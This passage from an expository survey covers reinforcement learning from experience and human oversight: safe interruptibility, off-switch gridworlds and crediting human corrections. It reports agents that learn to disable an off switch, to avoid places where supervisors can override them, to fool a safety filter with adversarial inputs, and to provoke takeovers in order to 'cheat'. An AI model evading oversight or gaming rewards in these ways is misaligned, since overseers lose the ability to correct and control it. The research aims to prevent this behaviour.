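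Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. A model that does not yet capture people's preferences well needs varied examples, which its own responses don't provide. Once it captures them well, it gains more from high-quality responses close to its current ability. The need for varied examples is the coverage problem again, because a model cannot practise behaviour it never produces.

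### Practice without new information

In these preference experiments, practice has a puzzling advantage. Suppose a company collects 10,000 human judgements about which of two summaries is better. It can train the language model directly on the judgements, as DPO does. Or it can train a reward model on them, have the language model write new summaries, and use the reward model's scores for reinforcement learning. The second method usually works better, even though it adds no information. The reward model is trained only on the 10,000 judgements, and the new summaries come from a model the company already has.

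Swamy and colleagues show how strange this is by proving that the two methods should give the same result under idealised conditions. A language model can itself serve as a reward model, which scores an answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

r(answer) = Σ_t log π(token t | text before it)

If the company's reward models can represent exactly the same preferences as its language models, finding the best reward model is equivalent to finding the best language model. Reinforcement learning then only converts that reward model into the corresponding language model. This equivalence holds whatever the size and coverage of the data, provided that training through a reward model and training the language model directly both reach their true optimum.

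A language model cannot delete a token it has written. It can only write a correction afterward, if it has learned to. So the usual argument for interaction, that a robot that acts can learn to recover from its mistakes, is also inconclusive for language models.

Their favoured explanation is that judging is often easier than doing, just as a sudoku that took an hour to solve can be checked in a minute. A model may be able to learn a simple rule for recognising good summaries from a few thousand judgements, but would need more to learn directly how to write them. Learning the rule first narrows the search to policies that do well by some simple rule, and reinforcement learning then uses computing power instead of more data to find one. The researchers tested this and other explanations by training models to summarise online posts, using the same optimiser for both methods so that it could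 not cause the difference. They found evidence against several rivals, including the idea that practice merely keeps the model closer to its starting point, but they say they can't rule these out entirely.

Acting can give a model new evidence when the feedback comes from the outside world. If a model writes a program and a computer runs it, the result may be something that no record contained. The same is true when a checker accepts or rejects a proof, or when a delivery arrives late. Practice against a fixed reward model, by contrast, reuses old evidence. Both kinds of practice count as on-policy learning, so knowing that learning is on-policy isn't enough to judge how much a model can learn from acting.

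### New abilities or better odds?

Even with outside feedback, a model can only learn from answers it writes. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this limits a model to what it could already do. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. Models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with enough attempts, often in the hundreds.

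For example, a base model might solve one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it might solve the first 90% of the time and never solve the second.

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, average over both problems | 15.5% | 96% |
| Trained model, average over both problems | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to anyone who wants one answer, but it has lost a solution that the base model could occasionally find. Yue, Chen and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning they studied, in which a model learns by acting, mostly raised the probability of solutions the base model could already produce. Distillation, in which a model learns by observing a stronger model's outputs, did extend the range of problems that a model could solve.

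One objection is that a base model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by bad reasoning. When Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) also required the reasoning to be correct, models trained by reinforcement stayed ahead of their base models on competition mathematics, however many attempts each model was given. Other researchers questioned whether the training had lasted long enough. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It then solved some problems that the base model had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the base model had been weak.

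These results are easier to reconcile if we consider solutions with many steps. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.1. It would write the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If training on easier problems raises the probability for each step to 0.9, the model will write the whole solution in about 35% of attempts. It can then solve a problem it would practically never have solved before, using only steps it could already take. Whether practice creates abilities or only selects them therefore depends partly on whether the training includes problems that lead up to the hard ones.

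### The dispute over experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton expect agents' own experience to matter much more than human data. They argue that models have already used up most of the high-quality human data in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that imitation can't take a system beyond what people know. They want agents to learn over long periods by interacting with the world, with rewards based on measurable results rather than a person's opinion of a proposed action. They say that raters who judge plans without seeing the consequences will mark down good ideas they don't understand.

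"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that a model trained on human thought from a few centuries ago would have explained the world with the physics of that time, however well it reasoned. People corrected such errors by testing their ideas. The paper's main example of a machine doing so is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated around 100 million more by working with a program that checks each step.

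Sutton made a more radical criticism later that year in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. This is true of the training objective, but what people write often depends on what happened, as when a clinical trial report gives the number of patients who recovered. Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2 also learned from records to predict what happens after an action, and their predictions were good enough to act on. V-JEPA 2 comes from a rival research programme. Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the V-JEPA 2 paper, has long argued that machines should learn about the world, and even how to act, largely by observation.

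The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's essay *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) responds to Sutton, who cites animals as learners that don't need to imitate text. A newborn zebra can run within an hour or so, too soon to have learned by trial and error, because evolution supplied most of what it needed. Karpathy regards pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution. It gives a system enough ability for reinforcement learning to build on. AlphaProof and Zephyr both fit this description. AlphaProof started from human proofs, and Zephyr gained most from its own responses after it had learned from others'.

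Both sides can therefore accept observation first and practice afterwards. They disagree about what limits a system once it has learned from the record. Silver and Sutton's argument is strong for questions whose answers aren't in any record, because somebody has to run the test. But it doesn't follow that the learner must run it. A model could suggest an experiment, a laboratory could carry it out, and the model could learn from the published result. Proposals for non-acting AI rely on this kind of arrangement. It would be far slower than the process that produced AlphaProof's 100 million proofs, because no laboratory could return results nearly as fast as a program can check proofs.

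## What does a learner learn when a human overrides its actions?

A supervised robot falls between an agent whose chosen actions all take effect and a model that only waits for a laboratory's results, because the robot chooses its own actions but a human sometimes replaces one. What it learns from these overrides depends partly on whether its software uses the robot's chosen action or the human's replacement in its calculations.

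### Two routes and a supervisor

Suppose the delivery robot can reach a laboratory by a long route, which always earns 8, or by a short route that crosses a service road. At the crossing it can "go" and earn 10, or "stop" and earn 0. On each visit, a supervisor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to replace "go" with "stop". Rewards are not discounted, and the robot tries both routes often enough to learn about each.

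| Algorithm | Action recorded after an override | Value of "go" | Value of the short route | Value of the long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | "Stop", which the robot executed | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Sarsa | "Stop", which the robot executed | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Q-learning | "Go", which the robot chose | 5 | 5 | 8 |

In the first row, the robot learns that going earns 10 and stopping earns 0. Q-learning values the short route by the better of the two, so it arrives at the value the route would have with no supervisor. Sarsa uses the actions the robot executed at the crossing, half of which were stops. Its estimate of 5 accurately predicts what the short route earns under supervision, but it also leads the robot to take the long route, which avoids the only place where the supervisor can override it. The robot doesn't need any concept of a supervisor to do this.

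The third row results from a logging error. The log records stops that the supervisor imposed as "go", along with the times the agent actually went. Q-learning therefore attributes the poor rewards of those stops to "go" and learns to avoid the crossing too.

If the supervisor blocks "go" every time, the robot never learns the value of "go", and its estimate stays where it started. A robot that started with an estimate of 0 has no reason to take the short route, while one that started with 12 will keep choosing "go" and will execute it on the first day the supervisor is away. If the supervisor blocks only some attempts, the robot learns more slowly. Suppose it chooses "go" on every visit and must execute it 100 times to get a reliable estimate. It then needs 200 visits on average if the supervisor overrides half of its choices, 1,000 if the supervisor overrides 90%, and 10,000 at 99%.

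It also matters that the supervisor decided by coin toss. Suppose the supervisor instead stops the robot whenever a cyclist is coming, which is half the time, and the robot's camera can't detect cyclists. Going when a cyclist is there would earn −30. Every recorded "go" still earned 10, so Q-learning still values going at 10, but without the supervisor, going would earn an average of −10. The cyclist is a confounder, like the severity of the patients' illness in the hospital records. Q-learning recovers the value of the unsupervised task only if whatever the supervisor reacts to is included in the robot's state or doesn't affect the reward.

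### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), asked how to keep a learner from adapting to overrides the way Sarsa does here. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of the task, it has more reason to stay indoors, even though its designers want it to bring in the boxes.

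Their solution starts by treating an override as a temporary change to the robot's own policy, rather than as something that the world does to it. In state s, the robot takes action a with probability

θ_t I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ_t I(s)) π(a | s)

Here π is the robot's own policy, and π_INT is the policy the override imposes, such as stopping. I(s) indicates whether the situation calls for an override, and θ_t limits the probability that the override takes effect.

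Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, for every rule about when to override and every policy an override might impose, there is some way of raising θ_t towards 1 that lets the learner's own policy eventually do as well as the best policy for the task without overrides. The robot should come to act as if nobody will override it again, however often somebody has done so.

A learner that maximizes its return under overrides does not meet this definition. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a task in which one policy has a discounted return of 2 without overrides, but at most 1.75 if overrides take effect at least half the time. Another policy never leads to an override and has a return of 1.8, so the learner switches to it.

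Q-learning is safely interruptible if it records the executed action and explores enough. Sarsa needs a small change to be safely interruptible. The modified version, Safe Sarsa, updates its estimate with a next action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the robot executed. At the crossing, that action would nearly always be "go", so the short route's estimated value is close to 10 and approaches 10 as the robot explores less.

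### Why overrides must leave room for exploration

Both results depend on the robot continuing to try every action. Orseau and Armstrong give a schedule that guarantees this even if the supervisor wants to override every visit. On the nth visit to a state, the robot explores at random with probability c/√n, and θ is 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. If there are m actions, the chance that the robot executes any particular one is then at least

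(1/m) × (c/√n) × (c′/√n) = cc′/(mn)

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the robot tries every action infinitely often. If the chance fell in proportion to 1/n² instead, the sum would be finite and the robot might stop trying some action for good.

This is a guarantee about the very long run. With two actions and both constants set to 1, each action is guaranteed an average of about 5 tries in 10,000 visits and about 7 in a million.

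The schedule also creates a safety problem, because θ is the probability that the robot responds once somebody has pressed the stop button. With c′ = 1, a robot on its hundredth visit would have a one in ten chance of ignoring a press, which is unacceptable if the supervisor pressed the button because the robot was about to drive off a ledge. If supervisors let enough visits pass without pressing the button, the robot can explore on those visits and respond to every press. But a careful supervisor would always block the most dangerous actions, so the robot cannot learn their value from its own experience.

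Orseau and Armstrong also considered the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down because shutdown would lower its expected reward. As a counterexample, they proved that an idealised agent, which can learn any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, can be safely interruptible in a slightly weaker sense. They set θ for this agent to 1 − 1/log(t + 1), so after a million steps it would still ignore about 7% of presses. The proof shows that resistance does not follow from intelligence alone. But no real computer could run the agent, so the proof is only weak evidence about the systems that people are likely to build.

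"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves scheduled overrides for later work. A robot that acts as if nobody will override it again has no reason to prepare for one. But if somebody switches it off at two o'clock every night, it should put down whatever it is carrying beforehand, without resisting the shutdown.

### When somebody overrides a different agent

A learner can also adapt to a human's overrides of another agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob behind him. Both cars earn rewards for speed and lose some for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is very close. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate. Adam's brakes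 still work, but he is now afraid to use them, even when there is snow on the road.

The original definition does not fit this case, because the best policy for one car depends on what the other is learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues replaced it with two conditions. Overrides must not stop the agents from exploring every combination of actions, and what an agent learns from a given state and action must not depend on how often overrides happen.

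With suitable schedules for exploration and overrides, Q-learning meets both conditions if every agent observes the others' actions. It can fail if each agent observes only its own. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive a reward of 1 if their choices match. If the second agent chooses 0 half the time, the first agent's average reward for choosing 0 is 0.5. If a human then forces the second agent to choose 1 in 80% of rounds, that average falls to 0.1, and the first agent cannot detect the cause.

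The researchers' remedy is to tell every agent when a human has overridden any of them, and to discard those steps. They proved that this works in their model, where the chance of an override depends on the situation and the chosen actions but not on what happens next. Discarding data is risky when overrides also depend on what happens next. Suppose the robot slips on ice on half of its trips along a route, and a supervisor takes over after each slip and ends the trip with no reward. The other trips earn a reward of 8. If the robot discards every trip with an override, it will value the route at 8, although the average reward is 4.

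### The off switch and the whisky

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested how small neural networks respond to overrides in simple games on a grid. In one game, a robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. On its way, it crosses a square where an off switch has a 50% chance of stopping it for the rest of the game. The robot can disable the switch by taking a detour to press a button. Pressing the button earns the most reward, but the researchers wanted a robot that would ignore it.

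The researchers compared A2C, an on-policy actor-critic algorithm, with Rainbow, a deep-learning version of Q-learning. Only A2C learned to press the button. The game interrupted the robot by replacing its chosen move, "left", with "up", which pushed it against a wall. Rainbow's result depended on which of these moves it recorded, and the researchers had to change their code so that it learned from "up" instead of "left".

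In another game, an agent should not ignore changes to its actions. The agent earns 50 points for reaching some gold and can collect another 5 by drinking a flask of whisky on the way. After drinking, it moves at random 90% of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky, but it learned to walk around the flask when the researchers replaced its Q-learning update with Sarsa's. Q-learning values the position after the drink as if the agent will follow the best policy from there, which is to walk straight to the gold, even though a drunk agent can't follow that policy.

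Leike and colleagues gave an explanation of these results that turned out to be incomplete. They said that on-policy learners adapt to changes in their actions and off-policy learners ignore them, which is what the results seemed to show.

### Which action the update uses

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) adds one element to the usual description of a reinforcement learning task: P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent's policy is π. If nothing interferes, this equals π(a | s). Otherwise it can describe the influence of a supervisor, a rule that blocks certain actions, a damaged motor or the effects of drinking whisky. It can also depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor inspects a neural network before allowing it to act.

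Three of the four learning objectives they studied define the value of an action as

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the expected value of Q(s′, a′)

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. They differ in how they choose the next action, a′. The fourth simply looks for the policy with the highest total reward.

| Learning objective | Next action, a′ | Example | Effect of overrides |
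|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | The one with the highest value | Q-learning | None |
| Virtual policy value | One drawn from the agent's own policy | Virtual Sarsa, which works like Safe Sarsa | None |
| Empirical policy value | The one that takes effect | Ordinary Sarsa | The agent avoids states where later overrides would cost it reward |
| Reward maximisation | None; the method compares whole policies | Evolution strategies | The agent adapts in any way that raises its reward |

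P_A does not appear in the definitions for the first two rows, so their solutions are the same as for the task without overrides. This argument is nearly all of Langlois and Everitt's proof. They also show that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa reach these solutions if the agent keeps a table of values and keeps executing every action in every state. The usual practice of occasionally choosing actions at random does not guarantee that every action keeps being executed, because a supervisor may block the random choices too.

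A learner adapts to overrides if the actions that took effect enter its estimate of what follows, whether it is on-policy or off-policy. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, since it evaluates the agent's current policy while the agent acts on it, but it ignores overrides just as Q-learning normally does. Q-learning is off-policy, but it adapts to overrides if its log contains the wrong action, as in the two-route example.

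Ordinary Sarsa's value estimates reflect later overrides but not an override of the action it is about to choose. The values it is meant to converge to may also not exist. Suppose the supervisor overrides the robot at the crossing only if the robot's policy is to take the short route every time. Under that policy, the short route is worth 5, so the robot should switch to the long one. Once it switches, the overrides stop and the short route is worth 10, so the robot should switch back. Langlois and Everitt prove that this can happen, using a similar example.

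They then repeated the two games, with a smaller grid for the whisky game, and ran each algorithm 15 times.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

The results match the theory, although some Virtual Sarsa runs in the off-switch game alternated between strategies. The researchers attribute this instability to a fixed step size.

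Every algorithm got one game right and the other wrong, because each either takes account of changed actions or doesn't. A designer can get both right by choosing which action to record in each case. Q-learning ignores the off switch if it records the executed action after an override. If it records the intended action after a drink, the stumbling becomes part of how the world responds to that action, so the robot learns to avoid the whisky. Recording the intended action, which was an error in the two-route example, is therefore correct when the designer wants the robot to learn about an impairment. This method is possible only when the change depends on what the agent was going to do in its current state, and not on the rest of its policy.

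### What ignoring overrides costs

Whether a robot earns more by ignoring overrides depends on whether they will continue. In the two-route example, a robot that ignores them takes the short route, which earns an average of 5 with the supervisor present and 10 without. A robot that has adapted takes the long route and earns 8 either way. The robot that adapted therefore earns more if the supervisor will be there for more than 40% of future trips, and the robot that ignores overrides earns more if the supervisor will be there for less than 40%. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that, in general, ignoring knowledge of how overrides work usually lowers an agent's return. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if the effects of its actions changed. The designers of a learner that ignores overrides have deliberately prevented one such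 adaptation.

How a robot learns from overrides affects supervision as well as reward. A robot that has switched to the long route no longer needs overriding, but the supervisor can no longer see how it behaves at the crossing. A falling rate of overrides can mean either that a robot has improved or that it has learned to stay away, so a supervisor who tracks the rate also needs to track where the robot goes. The robot that ignores overrides, by contrast, tries to "go" on every trip, so somebody has to stand at the crossing for as long as overrides are necessary.

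Those repeated attempts can be useful. In another experiment, Langlois and Everitt gave the agent a flawed reward function and a supervisor who blocked attempts to exploit the flaw. The method that maximised reward directly adapted its behaviour to the oversight and earned the most. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flaw despite being blocked, and earned little. Langlois and Everitt consider these two arguably preferable, because their attempts make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

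Safe interruptibility does not fix a flawed reward function. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct and ask only how to stop overrides from distorting what the robot learns from it. If crossing the road is dangerous in a way that the reward function misses, a safely interruptible robot will keep valuing "go" at 10 no matter how often the supervisor stops it. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, accordingly treats interruptibility as one part of corrigibility, the broader problem of building an advanced agent that lets its creators correct what they see as their mistakes.

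### From tables to large networks

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover agents that keep a separate estimate for every action in every state. Leike and colleagues tested networks with only two hidden layers of 100 units each, on grids of at most 100 squares, so their results provide little evidence about large models.

In a neural network, updates for one action can also shift the estimates for others, as in the tandem experiment. If a supervisor blocks "go" 99% of the time, nearly all the robot's updates at the crossing concern "stop", and these can distort its estimate of the value of "go" even when the update rule ignores overrides. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks to future work, but warned that a network might overfit to the states that overrides push it into. They suggested training it more often on steps that came long after the last override.

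Common engineering choices can also remove the protection. Many versions of Q-learning speed up learning by summing rewards over several steps before bootstrapping. With two steps, the update for the short route includes the reward at the crossing, which is 10 or 0 depending on the supervisor, so the route's value falls to 5. Similarly, Leike and colleagues turned this feature off in Rainbow because, with three-step returns, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky.

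Policy gradients are a bigger gap in the theory, because most reinforcement learning for language models relies on them. Orseau and Armstrong said it was unclear whether methods that search directly for a good policy, as policy gradients do, could easily be made safely interruptible. A2C, which pressed the button in the off-switch game, follows a policy gradient. In the two-route example, a policy gradient compares average returns of 5 and 8 and shifts the robot towards the long route. Discarding the overridden trips would bring the short route's average back to 10, but would bias the averages wherever supervisors react to accidents, as on the icy route.

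Neural networks can also find ways around an override that would not appear in a table. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which a filter was trained to block an agent's dangerous actions, but the agent learned to produce inputs that the filter misclassified.

A tabular agent has no memory of earlier steps, but many current agents do. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) studies drones whose navigation policies carry information from one moment to the next, and identifies work on modified actions as the closest formal model of its problem. When such a drone regains control, its memory includes a stretch of flight it did not choose. Even if the update rule handles overrides correctly, the policy may still misinterpret this memory.

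A language model may also learn about overrides without being overridden. Kenton and colleagues stress that in the modified-action model, the agent chooses an action without observing whether it will be overridden. It can adapt to overrides only through training. But a language model's training text describes off switches, and its instructions may mention a supervisor. Choosing the right update rule controls what the model learns from its own overrides, but does not remove this other information.

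Some recent methods in robotics deliberately teach robots to need fewer overrides. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one, RLIF, that counts the start of a human takeover as a negative reward. This is the opposite of safe interruptibility. It makes sense if the robot can avoid takeovers only by doing the task better, but if the robot can also avoid them by going where nobody is watching, the penalty reinforces that behavior too.

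*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) addresses the override mechanism instead of the learning rule. It defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, with no way for the agent to tamper with the mechanism. It recommends that developers put shutdown and override controls outside the agent's reasoning loop. That would keep the robot in the off-switch game from disabling its button, but the delivery robot could still take the long route, because doing so requires no tampering.

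## How can human corrections teach without misplacing credit?

A supervisor who overrides a robot often wants to teach it as well as stop it. The override is then a correction, because the human's action becomes training data. But when a human rescues a delivery, the log contains both the robot's and the human's actions and a single reward at the end, so a learning algorithm can easily credit the robot for what the human did.

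### Two ways to misread a rescue

One error is to credit the robot's policy with successes that depended on a human rescue. Suppose a robot completes 60 of 100 deliveries alone, and a supervisor rescues 35 of the other 40. The logged success rate is 95%, but the robot would manage only 60% by itself. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in robot arms trained to copy corrections. Humans took over frequently and those attempts ended in success, so the arms' own success rate was probably lower than their training curves suggested.

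The other error is to credit the action that made the rescue necessary. Suppose the robot can take a corridor, where it succeeds on 60% of trips, or drive into the loading bay, where it always gets stuck and a supervisor always completes the delivery. The log shows a 100% success rate for the loading bay, so the robot learns to get stuck. Parnichkun, Dailey and Yamashita (2022) warn in *ReIL* that this gives agents an incentive to "cheat" by producing bad actions that bring the supervisor in. The 100% figure is accurate while the supervisor is there, but it is a poor guide to what the robot should do alone.

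Designers may add a bonus for human actions to encourage the robot to try them, but this can make the error worse. With a single value function, bootstrapping passes the bonus back to earlier actions. If a takeover earns a bonus of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, an action five steps earlier receives credit of 0.99^5, or about 0.95. A successful delivery 100 steps away, also worth 1, adds only 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so a blunder that leads to a takeover can get a higher value than an action that leads to finishing the trip.

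Credit can be misplaced even without a bonus. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) divides a rescued attempt into normal behaviour, a poor stretch and the human's intervention, and notes that the reward for success propagates back through all three. It uses a model of the robot's progress to locate the poor stretch, then lowers the value estimates for the actions in it.

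In principle, an off-policy method can avoid the problem by valuing the action the robot would have taken at the moment of the takeover instead of the human's action. But because the human took over, the log does not show where the robot's action would have led. A neural network has to estimate that action's value, and the human's success may inflate the estimate. No result then corrects the overestimate, as with the passive network in the tandem experiment.

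Parnichkun and colleagues solve this by ending the episode, for the purposes of learning, when the supervisor takes over:

Q(s_t, a_t) ← R_t + γ(1 − Ω_t) Q(s_{t+1}, a′)

Here a′ is the robot's own next action, and Ω_t is 1 if the supervisor takes over at the next step and 0 otherwise. A takeover counts as the end of the episode, so nothing that happens after it can raise the value of what came before. But if every step gives a reward of −1, a takeover would also end these penalties, and the robot would learn to bring one about. The method therefore also gives each takeover a reward below the worst return the task allows. With a reward of −1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, that worst return is −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, so the reward for a takeover must be below −100.

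### Four lessons from the same takeover

Suppose the robot drives well for ten steps and then drifts towards a road for four. A supervisor takes over and completes the delivery in six more steps, which earns a reward of 1. What should the robot learn from this?

HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger in which the human decides when to take over, imitates the human's six steps. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) treats the takeover as a penalty. *Expert Intervention Learning* (EIL; Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) also learns from the steps the supervisor left alone. HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues built for their robot arms, stores the whole trip as ordinary off-policy data.

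| Method | Ten good steps | Four drifting steps | Six human steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Not used | Not used | Actions to imitate |
| RLIF | Reward 0 | Reward −1 for the last step, 0 for the others | Reward 0 |
| EIL | Good enough | Bad | Better than any alternative |
| HIL-SERL | Reward 0 | Reward 0 | Reward 1 for the last step, 0 for the others |

HG-DAgger assumes that the human's corrections are close to optimal. It avoids both credit errors because it doesn't estimate values, but it learns nothing about how to avoid needing a rescue. Luo, Dong and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies this will learn to brake hard at the last moment instead of learning to stay out of that situation.

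RLIF assumes only that the human is more likely to step in when the robot's action is worse than what the human would do. It doesn't require good corrections or a reward for the task. Luo and colleagues tested it with simulated experts of varying skill, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. Using an expert who scored only about 15, RLIF trained a one-legged hopping robot to score 108, while HG-DAgger reached 25 with the same expert.

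These weak experts were unusual, however, because they used a separate and much better value function to decide when to step in. Timing was crucial. In a task where a robot hand rotates a pen, RLIF averaged 78 with well-timed takeovers and 35 with random ones, while HG-DAgger averaged 54. With a real human supervisor, RLIF learned within 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole, and then succeeded every time.

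EIL treats an action as approved if the human doesn't take over. It learns a cost for each action in each state, and requires the cost to be below a threshold for unchallenged actions and above it for actions just before a takeover. During the takeover, the human's action must have a lower cost than any alternative. The method assumes that the expert takes over as soon as the robot stops doing well enough, and never before. If a distracted supervisor misses a mistake, EIL therefore treats the mistake as approved. With a human expert, a car learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, or about a minute of driving.

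HIL-SERL assumes the least about the human, because it evaluates the robot's and the human's actions by whether the task succeeds. It therefore needs a reliable reward, which in these experiments came from an image classifier that recognised success. The system stores human demonstrations in one dataset and everything that happens in training in another. Human corrections go into both, and each training batch draws equally from the two, so corrections get extra weight but the robot does not have to copy them.

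Luo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train robot arms on 12 tasks, including inserting a memory card into a computer and fitting a timing belt. Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training, and the trained arms succeeded in all 100 trials of every task. Arms trained by imitation succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average. They were trained using HG-DAgger with a comparable number of corrections in ten of the tasks, and using demonstrations alone in the other two, where takeovers were impractical. Without corrections, reinforcement learning inserted the memory card in only 48% of trials and never assembled a car dashboard, even with about ten times as many demonstrations.

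But HIL-SERL does not remove the credit errors. The researchers advise supervisors against repeatedly making long interventions that end in success, because these inflate the value estimates and can make training unstable, especially early on. They found that robots improved faster when the human made specific corrections and otherwise let them explore.

### When and how people correct robots

All these methods depend on assumptions about human supervisors, and researchers often test the methods with simulated humans that satisfy those assumptions. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied real people. Eight participants, all familiar with operating robots remotely, supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks with HIL-SERL's method. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 transitions, and the participants controlled the arm during about 40,000 of them. To judge the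 participants' actions, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and used its value estimates.

The participants tended to step in when the robot's progress had stalled. Just before a takeover, the robot's action was about as good, relative to the best available, as its actions at other times, but over the previous steps, the estimated value of its situation had levelled off or fallen. A rule based on recent progress predicted takeovers in new data better than a rule based on the latest action, catching 61% of them compared with 45%. However, only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were takeovers.

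This result complicates how RLIF and EIL learn from the timing of interventions. If a robot pushes a peg against the wrong part of a board for 20 steps before a person intervenes, the last push is no worse than the others, but RLIF gives the −1 only to that push. Bootstrapping can spread the penalty back to the earlier pushes, but also to the good actions before them.

The participants' corrections were often poor. The researchers estimated that corrections left, on average, 3.16 times as many steps to the goal as the best action would have. The ratio was 1.91 for demonstrations that people gave from the start of a task. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from the goal than before. Even so, the human's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections.

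Scoring against the reference policy may underrate people's corrections. Some objects can be picked up equally well from the left or the right, and a person who approaches from the side that the policy doesn't use will get a low score. Teegavarapu and colleagues think this explains much of the gap between the corrections and what the robots eventually learned. Having two good grasps also creates a problem for imitation, because a robot that has nearly mastered grasping from the left gains little from imitating a grasp from the right.

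Other recent methods also require less of the human. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) assumes only that the behaviour after a takeover is preferable to the behaviour before it, and learns from pairs of the two. Pairs from 876 corrections by real users were enough to train a useful estimate of what people valued. In the *Q-OIL* study, some takeovers moved the robot backwards, which suggests that even this weaker assumption sometimes fails. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses the timing of a person's correction, which most earlier methods ignored, as evidence about their goal.

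### Keeping a bonus where it belongs

Teegavarapu and colleagues concluded that a robot should treat corrections as suggestions about what to try. Their method, Q-OIL, gives a bonus to every action that the human takes, and uses two value functions, or critics, to stop the bonus from reaching the actions that led to the takeover:

Q_task(s, a) ← r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_opt(s, a) ← r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

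Here r is the task reward, and b is the bonus if the human chose the action and 0 otherwise. The robot's policy favours actions with a high Q_opt and, to a small extent, imitates the human's actions. But Q_opt takes its estimate of the next state's value from Q_task, which never includes a bonus. In the earlier example, with a bonus of 1, the human's action still gains 1, but the robot's action five steps earlier gains nothing instead of 0.95. As takeovers become rarer, they make up a smaller share of the training data, so the bonus matters less.

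The researchers tested a single critic in a simple game where an agent had to cross a grid of 400 squares. The bonus spread to every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. In simulated robot tasks, the version with two critics worked about equally well for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the version with one failed at the larger sizes. Separating the critics confines only the bonus, but the reward for a successful rescue still enters Q_task, so it can inflate the value of the blunder before it.

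Four people supervised six methods, including Q-OIL, on two simulated tasks, in 48 runs. Q-OIL did best, and HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. This suggests that HIL-SERL learns more slowly from corrections, which is consistent with its perfect scores elsewhere because the tasks and the amount of training were different. On a real robot arm, one person supervised three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort.

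Q-OIL also improved a large pretrained robot model on two tasks that need both arms. It put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 trials, while a method that combined imitation with reinforcement learning never did. In ten trials of pouring coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker, Q-OIL succeeded in seven and the other method in three. These tests are small, and because the real arm had a single supervisor, they cannot show how much the results depend on who gives the corrections.

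### Advice from a worse decision-maker

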